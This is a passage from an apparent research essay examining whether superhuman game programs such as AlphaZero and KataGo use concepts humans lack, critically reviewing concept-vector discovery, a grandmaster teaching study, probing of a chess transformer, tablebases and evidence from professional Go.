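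The trained network did much better than either baseline on many concepts, such as whether the player can capture the opponent's queen or faces checkmate on the next move. In McGrath and colleagues' longer preprint (2021), a probe halfway through the network accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. The probes did poorly on some other concepts, mostly about pawns. This may be partly because the probes could use only a small share of the network's units, whereas information about pawns tends to be spread over many squares.

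McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's forecast of the result using only the difference between the two sides in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After about 128,000 of a million training steps, the best weights were close to the piece values beginners learn, where a queen is worth about nine pawns.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the human concept, and a formula can predict the network's forecast without resembling how the network computes it. But the results support the presence version of the convergence claim in a case where human data can't be the explanation. The probes also gave much the same results when the researchers retrained AlphaZero from a different random start.

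The training runs did not always lead to the same opening moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, many experts consider two of Black's possible third moves equally good. Of four fully trained networks, two gave one of these moves a probability of 89% to 93%, and the other two gave the other move 86% to 89%. So one network's strong preference for a move may be an accident of training, even when the move is good.

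A probe can find only the concepts that researchers choose to look for. McGrath and colleagues therefore also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no list of concepts and approximates a network's activations as sums of a limited number of recurring patterns. People could interpret several of these patterns, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. The probes' scores for most listed concepts had also stopped rising by the middle of the network, so the later layers may be computing something else.

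### From a preferred line to a concept vector

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched those later layers for machine-unique concepts and then tried to teach them to grandmasters. They first reported the experiment in a preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), adds the raw scores and the results for each concept, and draws more cautious conclusions.

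Schut et al. (2023) define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing superfluous. Nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so the researchers can't find concept vectors by fitting linear probes. They get their labels from AlphaZero's search instead.

Before AlphaZero moves, the search explores a tree of possible continuations. The method picks out the line that AlphaZero prefers and another that it explored but rated lower, and assumes that some concept accounts for the preference. For instance, the preferred line might make the player's pieces more active. The concept should then be more strongly present at each step of the preferred line than at the same step of the rejected one. The method looks for a vector v that solves

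minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t up to T

where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations of a chosen layer after t moves along the preferred and the rejected line, T is the length of the line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v. If the preferred line works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality points the other way. Minimising the sum pushes most entries to zero, so v uses only a few of the layer's units. This is how Schut and colleagues put into practice the requirement that a concept contain nothing superfluous. The problem is convex, which means that a computer can reliably find the best solution without getting stuck on an inferior one.

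Suppose a layer has just two units. After the first move, unit A is higher by 1 in the preferred line than in the rejected one, and unit B is higher by 0.2. After the second move, A is again higher by 1, but B is lower by 0.3. If v has to separate the lines by at least 1 at each step, the cheapest solution gives A a weight of 1 and ignores B. (Some such margin is necessary, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy every inequality at no cost.)

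Schut and colleagues compare the preferred line with several rejected ones that branch off at different points, which adds inequalities and narrows the choice of v. But comparing a line of ten positions with five others still gives only about fifty inequalities, and a real layer has 16,384 units. Some vector will therefore almost always satisfy all the inequalities, even if AlphaZero's preference had no general idea behind it. The researchers accept that many of their vectors may apply to a single position, or may represent concepts that people already know.

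To make unfamiliar concepts more likely, the researchers searched only the late layers of AlphaZero's network. They also took positions from AlphaZero's games and kept only those where two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. (Elo is the rating system for chess players. A player rated 75 points higher should score about 61% against the weaker one.) AlphaZero probably learned the concepts behind these disagreements late in training, so they are more likely to be advanced. But they aren't necessarily new to people, who may have known them for centuries.

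AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the search on the same system. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the approach with public code. It uses a sparse autoencoder designed to identify the features that distinguish a better line from a worse one.

### Teaching an earlier AlphaZero

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the candidate concept from examples. It has four steps:

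1. Search a collection of positions for ones where AlphaZero's preferred and rejected lines satisfy the same inequalities for the same v. Schut and colleagues call these the concept's prototypes.
2. Choose as the student the latest saved version of AlphaZero from its training that picks the same best move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
3. Train the student on some of the prototypes to imitate the finished network's move probabilities.
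4. Test the student on the remaining prototypes, and compare it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

If v fits only a quirk of one position, its prototypes should have little in common, and studying some should help little with the rest. But in the examples the researchers show, after 50 passes through a small set of prototypes the students had reached a level on the test positions that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training.

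This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers link that figure to the rule for choosing the student, so the stage may have removed some candidates before any student had a chance to learn them.

Passing is also weaker evidence of a single new idea than it first appears. Students trained on a concept's prototypes also improved on random positions, and by more than students trained on random positions did. So the prototypes seem to be good study material in general, perhaps because they come from difficult positions where the best move matters. The students in the displayed examples also had a great deal to learn, because they started from a version of AlphaZero trained for only 16,000 steps. In the training run that McGrath and colleagues studied, a version at that stage lost all 100 games against one trained for 32,000 steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one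 of McGrath's co-authors, judged that it had a crude understanding of what the pieces are worth. Almost any lesson from the finished AlphaZero might help such a player.

### What AlphaZero's games contain that human games don't

Schut and colleagues chose their layers by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. They fed 17,184 positions from the two sets of games into AlphaZero's network and computed the rank of the activations at several layers. The rank is the number of independent directions needed to reproduce all the activations, and they use it as an informal stand-in for the number of concepts.

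| Layer | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (the encoded position) | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than the grandmasters' games, or about 5% more, so at least 412 of the directions in AlphaZero's games are missing from the human ones. The comparison doesn't limit how many directions appear only in the human games, and there might be many.

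The rank is a poor count of concepts because it gives a direction in which the activations barely vary the same weight as one that decides games. The activations also all come from AlphaZero's network, which trained on AlphaZero's games and may only make finer distinctions among the kinds of position common in those games. The rank would also miss any concept that grandmasters have and the network lacks.

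The extra directions might also reflect a greater variety of positions. Schut and colleagues reply that AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank at the input, 728 against 730, so greater variety can't explain the difference. But the input rank largely misses variety in how pieces combine, which is the kind that matters here. Suppose a rook stands on one of two squares and a king on one of two others. Three of the four combinations give the input a rank of three. The fourth doesn't raise that rank, because its encoding equals the second plus the third minus the first. But if the network has a unit that responds only to the fourth combination, adding it raises the rank inside the network. AlphaZero's games could therefore have a higher rank at layer 19 because they contain more combinations of familiar elements, without any new concept.

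The second filter uses the same comparison on each remaining vector v. The researchers extract the main directions of the human games (u₁ʰ, u₂ʰ, …) and of AlphaZero's games (u₁ᵃ, u₂ᵃ, …), then measure how well the first k directions of each kind can reconstruct v.

novelty = min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖², with both sums running from i = 1 to k

The first term is the error left by the human directions, and the second is the error left by AlphaZero's. A concept passes if the difference is positive for every k the researchers tried. The size of the difference does not matter, so a concept can pass even if the human directions leave 36% of its vector unexplained and AlphaZero's leave 35%.

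The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. Of 1,000 candidate vectors, 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both. The novelty filter is lenient partly because the vectors come from AlphaZero's games, which gives AlphaZero's directions an advantage, so even a familiar concept extracted from those games might pass. The filter also measures only what people play, and a grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it.

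Schut and colleagues argue that a numerical test is still better than asking experts whether an idea sounds new. Any description of an idea in words will resemble ideas that already have names, and a familiar idea, such as a sacrifice, can be new in the kind of position where AlphaZero uses it.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four of the world's best players, all of whom held or had held a world championship title. A chess blogger's post, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, lists them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had already analysed AlphaZero's games for McGrath and colleagues, so at least one participant knew its style well when the study began.

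Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts over three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, the grandmasters looked for the best move in each puzzle and explained their thinking. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's answers, including the continuations it had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described any concept in words.

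The preprint gave the scores as percentages, which rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Three of the grandmasters had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16, so these percentages correspond to 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The journal version prints the counts, with one puzzle fewer in the last test:

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's answers | After |
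|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores went up for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and went down for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But this standard error does not fit their other figures. The 13 changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, and even the least spread-out set with eight increases, three zeros and two decreases has a standard error of about 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still unlikely to be luck alone if the puzzles were equally hard in both tests.

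The first grandmaster accounts for five of the 11 extra puzzles solved. The other three together went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, a rise that luck could fairly easily produce. The first grandmaster also started from zero, and the player with the highest initial score improved the least. Perhaps the players with the most to learn improved the most, but we would also expect this pattern if some players were unlucky in the first test and had ordinary luck in the second.

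However, all four grandmasters improved. If the lesson had no effect and the two tests were equally hard, each player would have at most a 1 in 2 chance of improving, and the chance of all four improving would be at most 1 in 16.

### A bishop that moves twice

Schut and colleagues describe in detail one concept on which a grandmaster solved none of four puzzles in the first test and two of four in a later one. In one puzzle from the first test, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move that follows the usual advice to bring out the pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero instead played the bishop to g5. In its main line, Black attacks the bishop by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The bishop is then where the grandmaster put it, but Black has made an extra pawn move.

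Black's free move, pawn to h6, weakens the shelter around the king, though a free move usually helps the player who gets it. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, usually counted as nine pawns, for a bishop and a knight worth about six together. White then continues developing pieces, without forcing checkmate or winning the material back at once. White has the better position, but the same sacrifice would lose if Black's pawn were still on h7.

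In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move, partly to prepare a pawn sacrifice right in front of White's king. The sacrifice gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster missed this as well. After seeing AlphaZero's continuation, the grandmaster clearly explained several uses of the queen move but called the pawn advance "not natural".

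It is harder to say what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They admit that this description may be incomplete, and that it isn't immediately clear why these applications of known principles form one distinct concept. They also built a graph of the relations between AlphaZero's concept and known human ones, which linked it to White's control of space and to the recapture of pieces. Those links fit the puzzles, but they would also fit a lot of other chess.

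The main evidence for a single concept is therefore the vector, which satisfies the inequalities in both positions. Chess players have long known about all of the concept's elements, which are provoking weaknesses, sacrificing queens and gaining space. AlphaZero's contribution is to combine them in positions where doing so goes against human principles. In terms of the three senses of "alien", this concept has no name yet, but people can see everything it involves and follow the explanation afterwards.

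The improvement from none to two doesn't by itself show that the grandmaster learned the concept. Suppose a player has a 25% chance of solving each puzzle, with or without a lesson. The player would fail all four puzzles in the first test and solve at least two in the second for about 8% of concepts.

The failures are just as hard to interpret. The five concepts that showed no gain may still be learnable. Suppose every lesson worked equally well and raised the chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 50%. With four puzzles in each test, about a third of the 13 concepts, or between four and five, would still show no gain, and one or two of these would show a decline. In the actual results, five showed no gain, and two of these declined. Each grandmaster was also taught different concepts, so nobody can check whether a second player would have failed on the same ones. Schut and colleagues mention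 overthinking as another possible cause of poor scores. A player who has just seen a dozen strange moves may reject a simple move that is correct.

### What the lesson may have taught

The study had no control group of grandmasters. Some of the machine students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's answers to unrelated puzzles, so we can't separate the effect of learning a particular concept from that of practice or of getting used to AlphaZero's style. The grandmasters may simply have learned to distrust the natural move. The journal version acknowledges this possibility but argues that players at this level routinely look for unobvious ideas anyway. This is true, but most of them do it in positions where an obvious idea might well be best. Every puzzle in the study came from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero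 disagreed, and a grandmaster who worked this out would search differently.

The two tests also used different puzzles, but the researchers divided them at random, according to the journal version. Large differences in difficulty are unlikely between sets of 52 and 51 puzzles. They are much more likely for a single grandmaster or a single concept, which is another reason not to read much into individual results.

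A more serious problem is that an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. According to an appendix to the preprint, the researchers marked the right move as wrong if the reasoning behind it was wrong, which makes lucky guesses less of a concern. But they did not restrict the puzzles to positions with a single best move, so a grandmaster could find an equally good move and get no credit for it. As the Ruy Lopez example shows, AlphaZero can strongly prefer one of two moves that experts consider equal, and another training run can produce the opposite preference. Some of the improvement may therefore be in predicting this particular AlphaZero's moves rather than in playing better chess.

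Stronger evidence would come from positions where AlphaZero's move is clearly better than any alternative, or from using a strong engine to measure how much each of the grandmasters' moves worsens their position. A grandmaster who had learned a useful concept would make smaller errors on average, even when choosing a different move from AlphaZero.

A correct answer doesn't show what the player lacked before. The blogger suspects that the grandmasters already knew the ideas and missed the moves because they calculate less well than AlphaZero. If so, the lesson may have helped them recognise where a known idea works, which is valuable to a chess player but a smaller change than learning a new concept.

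None of these problems makes the opposite conclusion more likely. Strong players did improve after studying about a dozen examples in limited time and without explanation. Schut and colleagues suggest that players might learn more with extra time, or by trying moves against AlphaZero and seeing its replies. They call the result a proof of concept, and it does show that examples can help grandmasters despite the gap between them and AlphaZero.

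### The candidates that nobody taught

To assess the learnability version of the convergence claim, we would like to know what share of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn. We can't determine this from the study, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed both filters. If we take all eight improvements at face value, people would learn ten or eleven of every 1,000 candidates, or about 1%. If every discarded candidate was worthless, the share of real concepts they learned would be eight in 13, or about 62%. Nothing in the study favours either figure, and the true share could be higher than both, since some of the five failures may have been bad luck.

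A discarded candidate may have been noise, which is probably the most common case because a vector with 16,384 entries can easily satisfy a few dozen inequalities. It may have been a concept that people already have, which the novelty filter is meant to detect. Or it may have been a real concept that the student could not learn from the examples, perhaps because it builds on concepts the student lacked, or because learning it takes far more than a small set of positions. Candidates of this last kind are the most likely to be alien in the strongest sense, and the teachability filter removes them along with the noise.

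The student in this filter is a network with AlphaZero's own architecture, so the filter does not select directly for what people can learn. Such a student might easily learn something that no grandmaster could, such as a rule that weighs hundreds of small details of a position at once. The human players' improvement on most of the surviving concepts was therefore not guaranteed. But the method also favours simple concepts before either filter applies, because it searches only for sparse, linear directions and assumes that one concept explains each plan. It would miss a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly, or one that affects AlphaZero's choices only in combination with several others.

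Researchers could try teaching the rejected concepts to a stronger student, one that already plays at nearly AlphaZero's level. If that student learned a concept from the same examples, the concept was probably not noise. Grandmasters could then try to learn such concepts alongside ones that had passed, while a control group studied unrelated positions. If the grandmasters consistently failed only on the rejected concepts, this would be the first real evidence from chess that humans cannot learn some of AlphaZero's concepts.

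## When people cannot explain a superhuman move, is a concept missing or only calculation?

In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and astonished the commentators with move 37 of the second game. DeepMind's team estimated that a person would have about a one in 10,000 chance of playing it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests that AlphaGo based the move on a general concept that people have yet to understand.

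Experts can fail to explain a move for at least three reasons. They may lack a concept, they may have all the relevant concepts but weight them differently from the program, or the move may work only because of a long calculation that no short idea summarises.

An experienced chess player can tell at a glance whether a lone king can catch a pawn that is running to promote. The player pictures a square whose side is the pawn's remaining path and checks whether the king can step inside it. A beginner who lacks this concept has to count moves for both sides and can't see how the player answered so quickly. Once somebody draws the square, the beginner can use it in every such race.

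Different weights on familiar concepts can produce equally puzzling moves. Suppose a move loses a pawn but gives the player's pieces ten more squares to go to. Someone who values each extra square at 0.05 of a pawn will think the move loses half a pawn overall, while a program that values each square at 0.15 will rate it as a gain of half a pawn. AlphaZero's tendency to push a rook's pawn far up the board, which restricts the enemy king, may be an example. The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves* describes how grandmaster Matthew Sadler and a co-author sorted such habits into a taxonomy, which would have been hard if the habits had made no sense to them.

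If a move rests on calculation alone, it is good because of what happens in thousands of particular continuations, and no explanation of it is much shorter than the continuations themselves. In that case, the program has no abstraction that people lack.

Schut and colleagues list much the same three sources of superhuman play in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*: computing power, new knowledge, and new ways of reasoning with old knowledge. They set computing power aside and treat the other two as one, so their grandmaster study does not distinguish between them.

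### Perfect play without concepts

An endgame tablebase is a complete solution of chess for positions with a few pieces left. A computer builds it by starting from every checkmate and working backwards. It marks the positions in which a player can give mate in one move, then those in which the opponent cannot avoid reaching one of these, and so on until there is nothing more to mark. All remaining positions are draws. The table gives the result of every position and the number of moves the winner needs, so a program that looks up its moves there plays perfectly. Tablebases now cover positions with up to seven pieces.

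Stiller (1996) used this method in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* to analyze endings with six pieces, which meant handling 7.7 billion positions at once. In one position, White has a rook and a knight against two knights and needs 243 moves of perfect play to force a decisive capture. Later analysis found the quickest checkmate takes 262 moves. For most of these moves, a person can see no progress. A chess writer who published the full solution thought a grandmaster would understand it no better than someone who had learned the game the day before.

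People have judged such endings with mixed success. Stiller recounts that experts from 1634 onwards considered a queen against two bishops a draw, until a computer analysis published in 1986 found a win that takes 71 moves. But the Latvian analyst Friedrich Amelung argued in the early 1900s that a rook and bishop beat two knights. The world champion Max Euwe later disagreed, but the tablebase largely supports Amelung, since the side with the rook wins from about 95% of positions. A person can evidently have a good rule for judging who is winning without being able to summarize how to win.

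People can learn to play some solved endings. *A Database as a Second* describes a 1992 tournament game in which Jan Timman adjourned against Jonathan Speelman in a position that could lead to two bishops against a knight. Timman prepared with published computer analysis of that ending and won. *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (2009) describes a partly automatic method for extracting teachable knowledge about checkmate with a bishop and a knight, a standard but difficult ending. It also says that finding such knowledge in tablebases is extremely difficult.

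*Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases* (Sadikov and Bratko, 2006) made the task easier by not requiring the fastest win. Its method divides an ending into stages, each with its own objective, and aims to reach those objectives reliably. More generally, a person who cannot explain why an engine's move is best may still have a good explanation of a slightly slower way to win.

Nobody has found a short explanation of the 243-move win or proved that none exists. The tablebase shows that perfect play doesn't require such an explanation, because the table contains only results and move counts.

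### Do human concepts fade inside a chess network?

A neural network is harder to judge than a tablebase because it may contain concepts, calculation or both. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts in different layers of a chess transformer with 270 million parameters. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. This one takes a position as input in the form of a string of symbols and plays at grandmaster level without search.

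They used the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions that experts sorted by strategic theme, and chose six concepts from it:

- control of the centre
- pawn play in the centre
- knight outposts
- open files and diagonals
- advancing the pawns on the king's side
- advancing the pawns on the queen's side

They then trained three kinds of probe on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network. Accuracy was mostly between 70% and 85% in layers 2 and 5, but had fallen to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. Guessing would give 50%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the early layers represent chess much as people do and that the later ones move towards "alien representations".

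The fall in accuracy has a simpler possible explanation. The last layers have to produce a judgment about a move, and they can drop information that judgment no longer needs. A probe that finds less of a human concept in layer 15 therefore doesn't show that an alien concept has replaced it. Schut and colleagues make a similar suggestion in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* about the part of AlphaZero's network that forecasts the result. They needed more examples there to find concepts such as the presence of a bishop, and speculate that the network may have merged bishops with knights by that stage.

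The network's training also makes it a poor test of how superhuman play affects concepts. AlphaZero learned by self-play, whereas researchers at Google DeepMind trained this transformer to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations of positions from human games. It must approximate in one pass what Stockfish computes by searching, so its later layers might do something closer to calculation. And since it plays at grandmaster level, it does not need any concept that grandmasters lack.

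AlphaZero would be the better place to look for such drift, and there the same test suite gives a different result. Schut and colleagues fitted concept vectors to four late layers and counted how often a position with the concept scored at least as high as one without it:

| Human concepts | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of particular pieces | 99% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
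| Themes of the Strategic Test Suite | 92% | 92% | 92% | 90% |
| Ingredients of Stockfish's evaluation | 76% | 75% | 73% | 77% |

These percentages are not directly comparable with those for the transformer, because ranking two positions is easier than classifying a single position. One of the probes used by Lomasov and colleagues, a logistic regression, does the harder task. If the scores of positions with and without the concept follow bell curves of equal width, a vector that ranks 92% of pairs correctly would classify about 84% of single positions correctly, which is still far above the transformer's 50% to 65%.

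The rest of the gap may be due to the probes as much as the networks. Two of the three transformer probes, including one adapted from AlphaZero's concept vectors, read the activations at only one of the 79 places in the network's sequence. The third read all 79, which should have helped, but its reported accuracy on ordinary chess positions was 57% to 67%, compared with 77% to 86% for the concept vectors. The scores evidently depend on the probe as well as on what the network contains.

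Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 expert-annotated positions from Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start so that players cannot rely on memorised openings. They describe a 10% to 20% drop in accuracy for probes trained on ordinary chess, and take this as a sign that the network has memorised patterns instead of learning principles. But in their detailed results, the drop ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averages 7.6, and the concept vectors are still right 71% to 77% of the time. Most probes lose some accuracy on a new kind of data, so this looks more like partial transfer than a lack of understanding.

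To show that a concept has disappeared, researchers would need to show that the network no longer uses it. Schut and colleagues found evidence of the opposite in AlphaZero. When they pushed the activations of late layers slightly in the direction of a concept vector, the program's moves followed the concept more often. So at least some human strategic ideas still influence AlphaZero's choices near the end of its computation.

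### Explanations written as code

Another approach is to test whether any short idea accounts for an engine's preferences, without looking inside the engine. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) used language models to write such ideas as small programs. Each program, or motif, takes a position and returns True or False. For example, a motif might check whether the player to move has a safe king and more active pieces.

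The test uses 100 positions from master games in which Stockfish's best move keeps an advantage worth about a pawn, while a weaker move loses it. Stockfish then plays on from both moves. A language model sees four boards that follow the good move and four that follow the weaker one, and has to find a motif that separates them. Press and Golubev score the motif on 24 boards the model has not seen:

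- eight follow the good move and keep the advantage
- eight follow the weaker move
- eight follow the good move at first, but then the player throws the advantage away

The score is the lowest of the three accuracies. The last group is used to detect motifs that fit by accident. In one case, when asked directly for an explanation, Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 checked only whether White's queen stood on d1 and Black's on a5. This condition separated all the examples, but it was also true of every board on which the player had thrown away the advantage, so it scored zero.

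Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, first builds a stock of general motifs. A language model proposes 100 motifs, one at a time. BinProp keeps those that are true more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, unless they mostly duplicate a better motif. For example, "Ahead in material" is true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. To explain a particular move, BinProp picks motifs from this stock that fit the example boards. With Fable 5 it averaged 29.6%, the best result of any model, compared with 3.1% when Fable 5 was asked directly. The best score for any model asked directly was 17.3%.

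A rule that answered True or False at random would average about 35%, because it would get roughly half of each group right. Real motifs often give the same answer on all the boards from one game, so they get at least one group entirely wrong and score zero. The scores are therefore useful for comparing methods, but 29.6% does not mean that the motifs explain 29.6% of Stockfish's advantage. Press and Golubev also report that the average would reach 66.0% if someone picked, with hindsight, the best motif that any of the eight models had offered for each position. This is weaker evidence that short explanations exist than it appears, because the models offered up to 24 motifs per position, and the best of 24 random rules would average about 60%.

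Fifteen titled players, including nine FIDE Masters and three International Masters but no grandmasters, also compared the explanations. They saw two positions and two explanations from the same model, and chose the explanation that better showed why one position was superior. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no real preference. Two players who judged the same question agreed only 63% of the time. On questions with at least 75% agreement, the preference for BinProp rose to 66.9%, but the interval still just included 50%.

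As Press and Golubev point out, none of this tests Stockfish's own reasoning. The language models have no access to the engine's internal activations, and a motif's score measures how well it separates favourable boards from unfavourable ones. Stockfish evaluates millions of positions per second and could favour the same boards without computing anything like the motif. A good score would show that people can have a useful explanation of the move, which is relevant to whether they can learn from it, but it would not show which concepts the engine has.

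A low score is harder to interpret because the right idea may not be among those the language model can produce, the method may have chosen the wrong motif, or no short idea may exist. But the test excludes forced checkmates and positions in the middle of a tactical exchange, where calculation is most likely to be the whole explanation.

Some of the motifs would be new to most players but easy to grasp. One from Claude Opus 5 compares the share of each side's legal moves that risk losing the moved piece. Another, from the open model GLM-5.2, counts material only in a small block of central squares. If an engine used a rule like these, it would be using a concept that people lack but could learn quickly.

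### What Go professionals learned from machines

If superhuman programs were better only because they calculate more, people should not be able to learn much from them. Professional Go provides a natural experiment for testing this. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's own choice.

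The quality of professional Go play changed little for 66 years, then rose markedly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the arrival of other superhuman programs in 2017. Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game, and their new moves became better. Before 2016, a move that departed from known sequences scored on average 0.61 points lower on the researchers' quality index than other moves did. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.09.

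Professionals may simply have memorised the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory should not help:

- About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too.
- So did replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations.
- So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 about 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained.

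The first of these checks is weaker because a player could have memorised a program's second choice. The improvement in later moves is more convincing, since no one can memorise replies to positions that have never occurred.

The study does not isolate the cause. All professionals gained access to the programs at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group, and a tool that points out every mistake would improve people's play even if it taught no new ideas. The study also uses KataGo to evaluate play, so players who merely came to favor the moves it rates highly would appear to improve. Still, KataGo is so much stronger than people that those moves are usually good. People seem to have learned at least part of what makes the programs stronger, in a form that works in unfamiliar positions. This is evidence against calculation as the whole explanation, but it is equally consistent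 with players learning new concepts and with their weighing old ones differently.

### Do people need new words?

Hewitt and colleagues think people will need new words to understand machines. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts look alike. Researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new label, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. People could also combine a new word with other words, as they do with "house" in "houseboat".

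They consider the objection that existing words are enough, since people can always describe an unfamiliar concept at greater length. They largely accept this, but answer that such descriptions would be too cumbersome, like having to define a house every time one is mentioned. Their case for new words is therefore practical. Their concession also supports the learnability version of the convergence claim, because if a long description in ordinary language is enough, people can understand the concept even though it has no name.

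Hewitt and colleagues are less persuasive when they respond to the idea that people's and machines' concepts will converge as models improve. They argue that superhuman machines will probably widen the gap, because people by definition do not know how to do what only such machines can. But a gap in performance need not be a gap in concepts. Tablebases play better than any grandmaster and contain no concepts at all. Similarly, until someone shows that Move 37 applies a general idea, nobody knows whether there is a concept to name.

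Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that people can have a word for a concept before they understand it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed a way to teach what the word means, using a hypothetical version of AlphaZero that can hold a conversation. It would work out what a player already understands, introduce a name for a new chess concept, and set puzzles to match the player's difficulties. The player could also ask whether the concept applies to a given position, which nobody could do in the grandmaster study.

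### Telling the explanations apart

To classify a baffling move, a researcher could first check whether AlphaZero's network favours it without any search. If it does, the program does not need a long search to find the move. If the move becomes attractive only after the search has examined many continuations, calculation is the more likely explanation. The test is not conclusive, because a network can do some calculating in a single pass. Lomasov and colleagues cite work that found evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess network.

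To test whether the engine uses human concepts but weighs them differently, a researcher could fit weights to a list of human concepts so that they best predict the engine's choices in ordinary positions. If the same weights also predict the baffling moves, no new concept is needed to explain them. The formula has to stay simple, because one with thousands of combinations of concepts could contain a new concept.

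If people cannot explain a move because they lack a concept, that concept should affect the program's choices in many positions. If a direction in the network's activations represents the concept, removing that direction should stop the program from choosing a whole family of moves while leaving the rest of its play mostly intact. People who study examples of the concept should also do better than a control group in new positions with different continuations, even with too little time to calculate them. If the move depends on calculation alone, studying one position should not help with the next, and shifting a single distant pawn may turn the move into a mistake.

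Solved endgames would be good for trying out these tests, because the tablebase gives the true result of every move. Researchers could train a network on the endings and run the tests without telling the analysts which ending they were looking at. The tests should detect a teachable idea in the checkmate with bishop and knight. If they also detect one in the 243-move win, either the tests are too easy to pass or someone has explained that win for the first time.

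## Can a superhuman player rely on a fragile concept?

The chess studies looked for concepts that a machine has and people lack. The reverse is well documented in Go. KataGo, the superhuman program that Shin and colleagues used to grade professional play, misjudges a kind of position that an ordinary club player can read, and people who know about this weakness can beat it.

### Living and dead stones

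In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent occupies the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it even by moving first, and dead if its owner cannot save it even by moving first. The surest way to live is to enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both, but a stone played into one eye while the other is open has no liberties, and most rules forbid that move. A group without two eyes can still survive by winning a race to capture. Suppose a black group with four liberties and a white group with six surround each other, and neither has an eye. Even if Black starts, White fills Black's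 last liberty and captures the group while two of White's own liberties are still open.

Nobody can play Go competently without the concept of an "alive" group. Dead stones count for the opponent at the end, so a player who can't tell living groups from dead ones doesn't know who is ahead. "Alive" is also an abstraction, because it replaces a vast number of possible continuations with the one fact that matters for the result.

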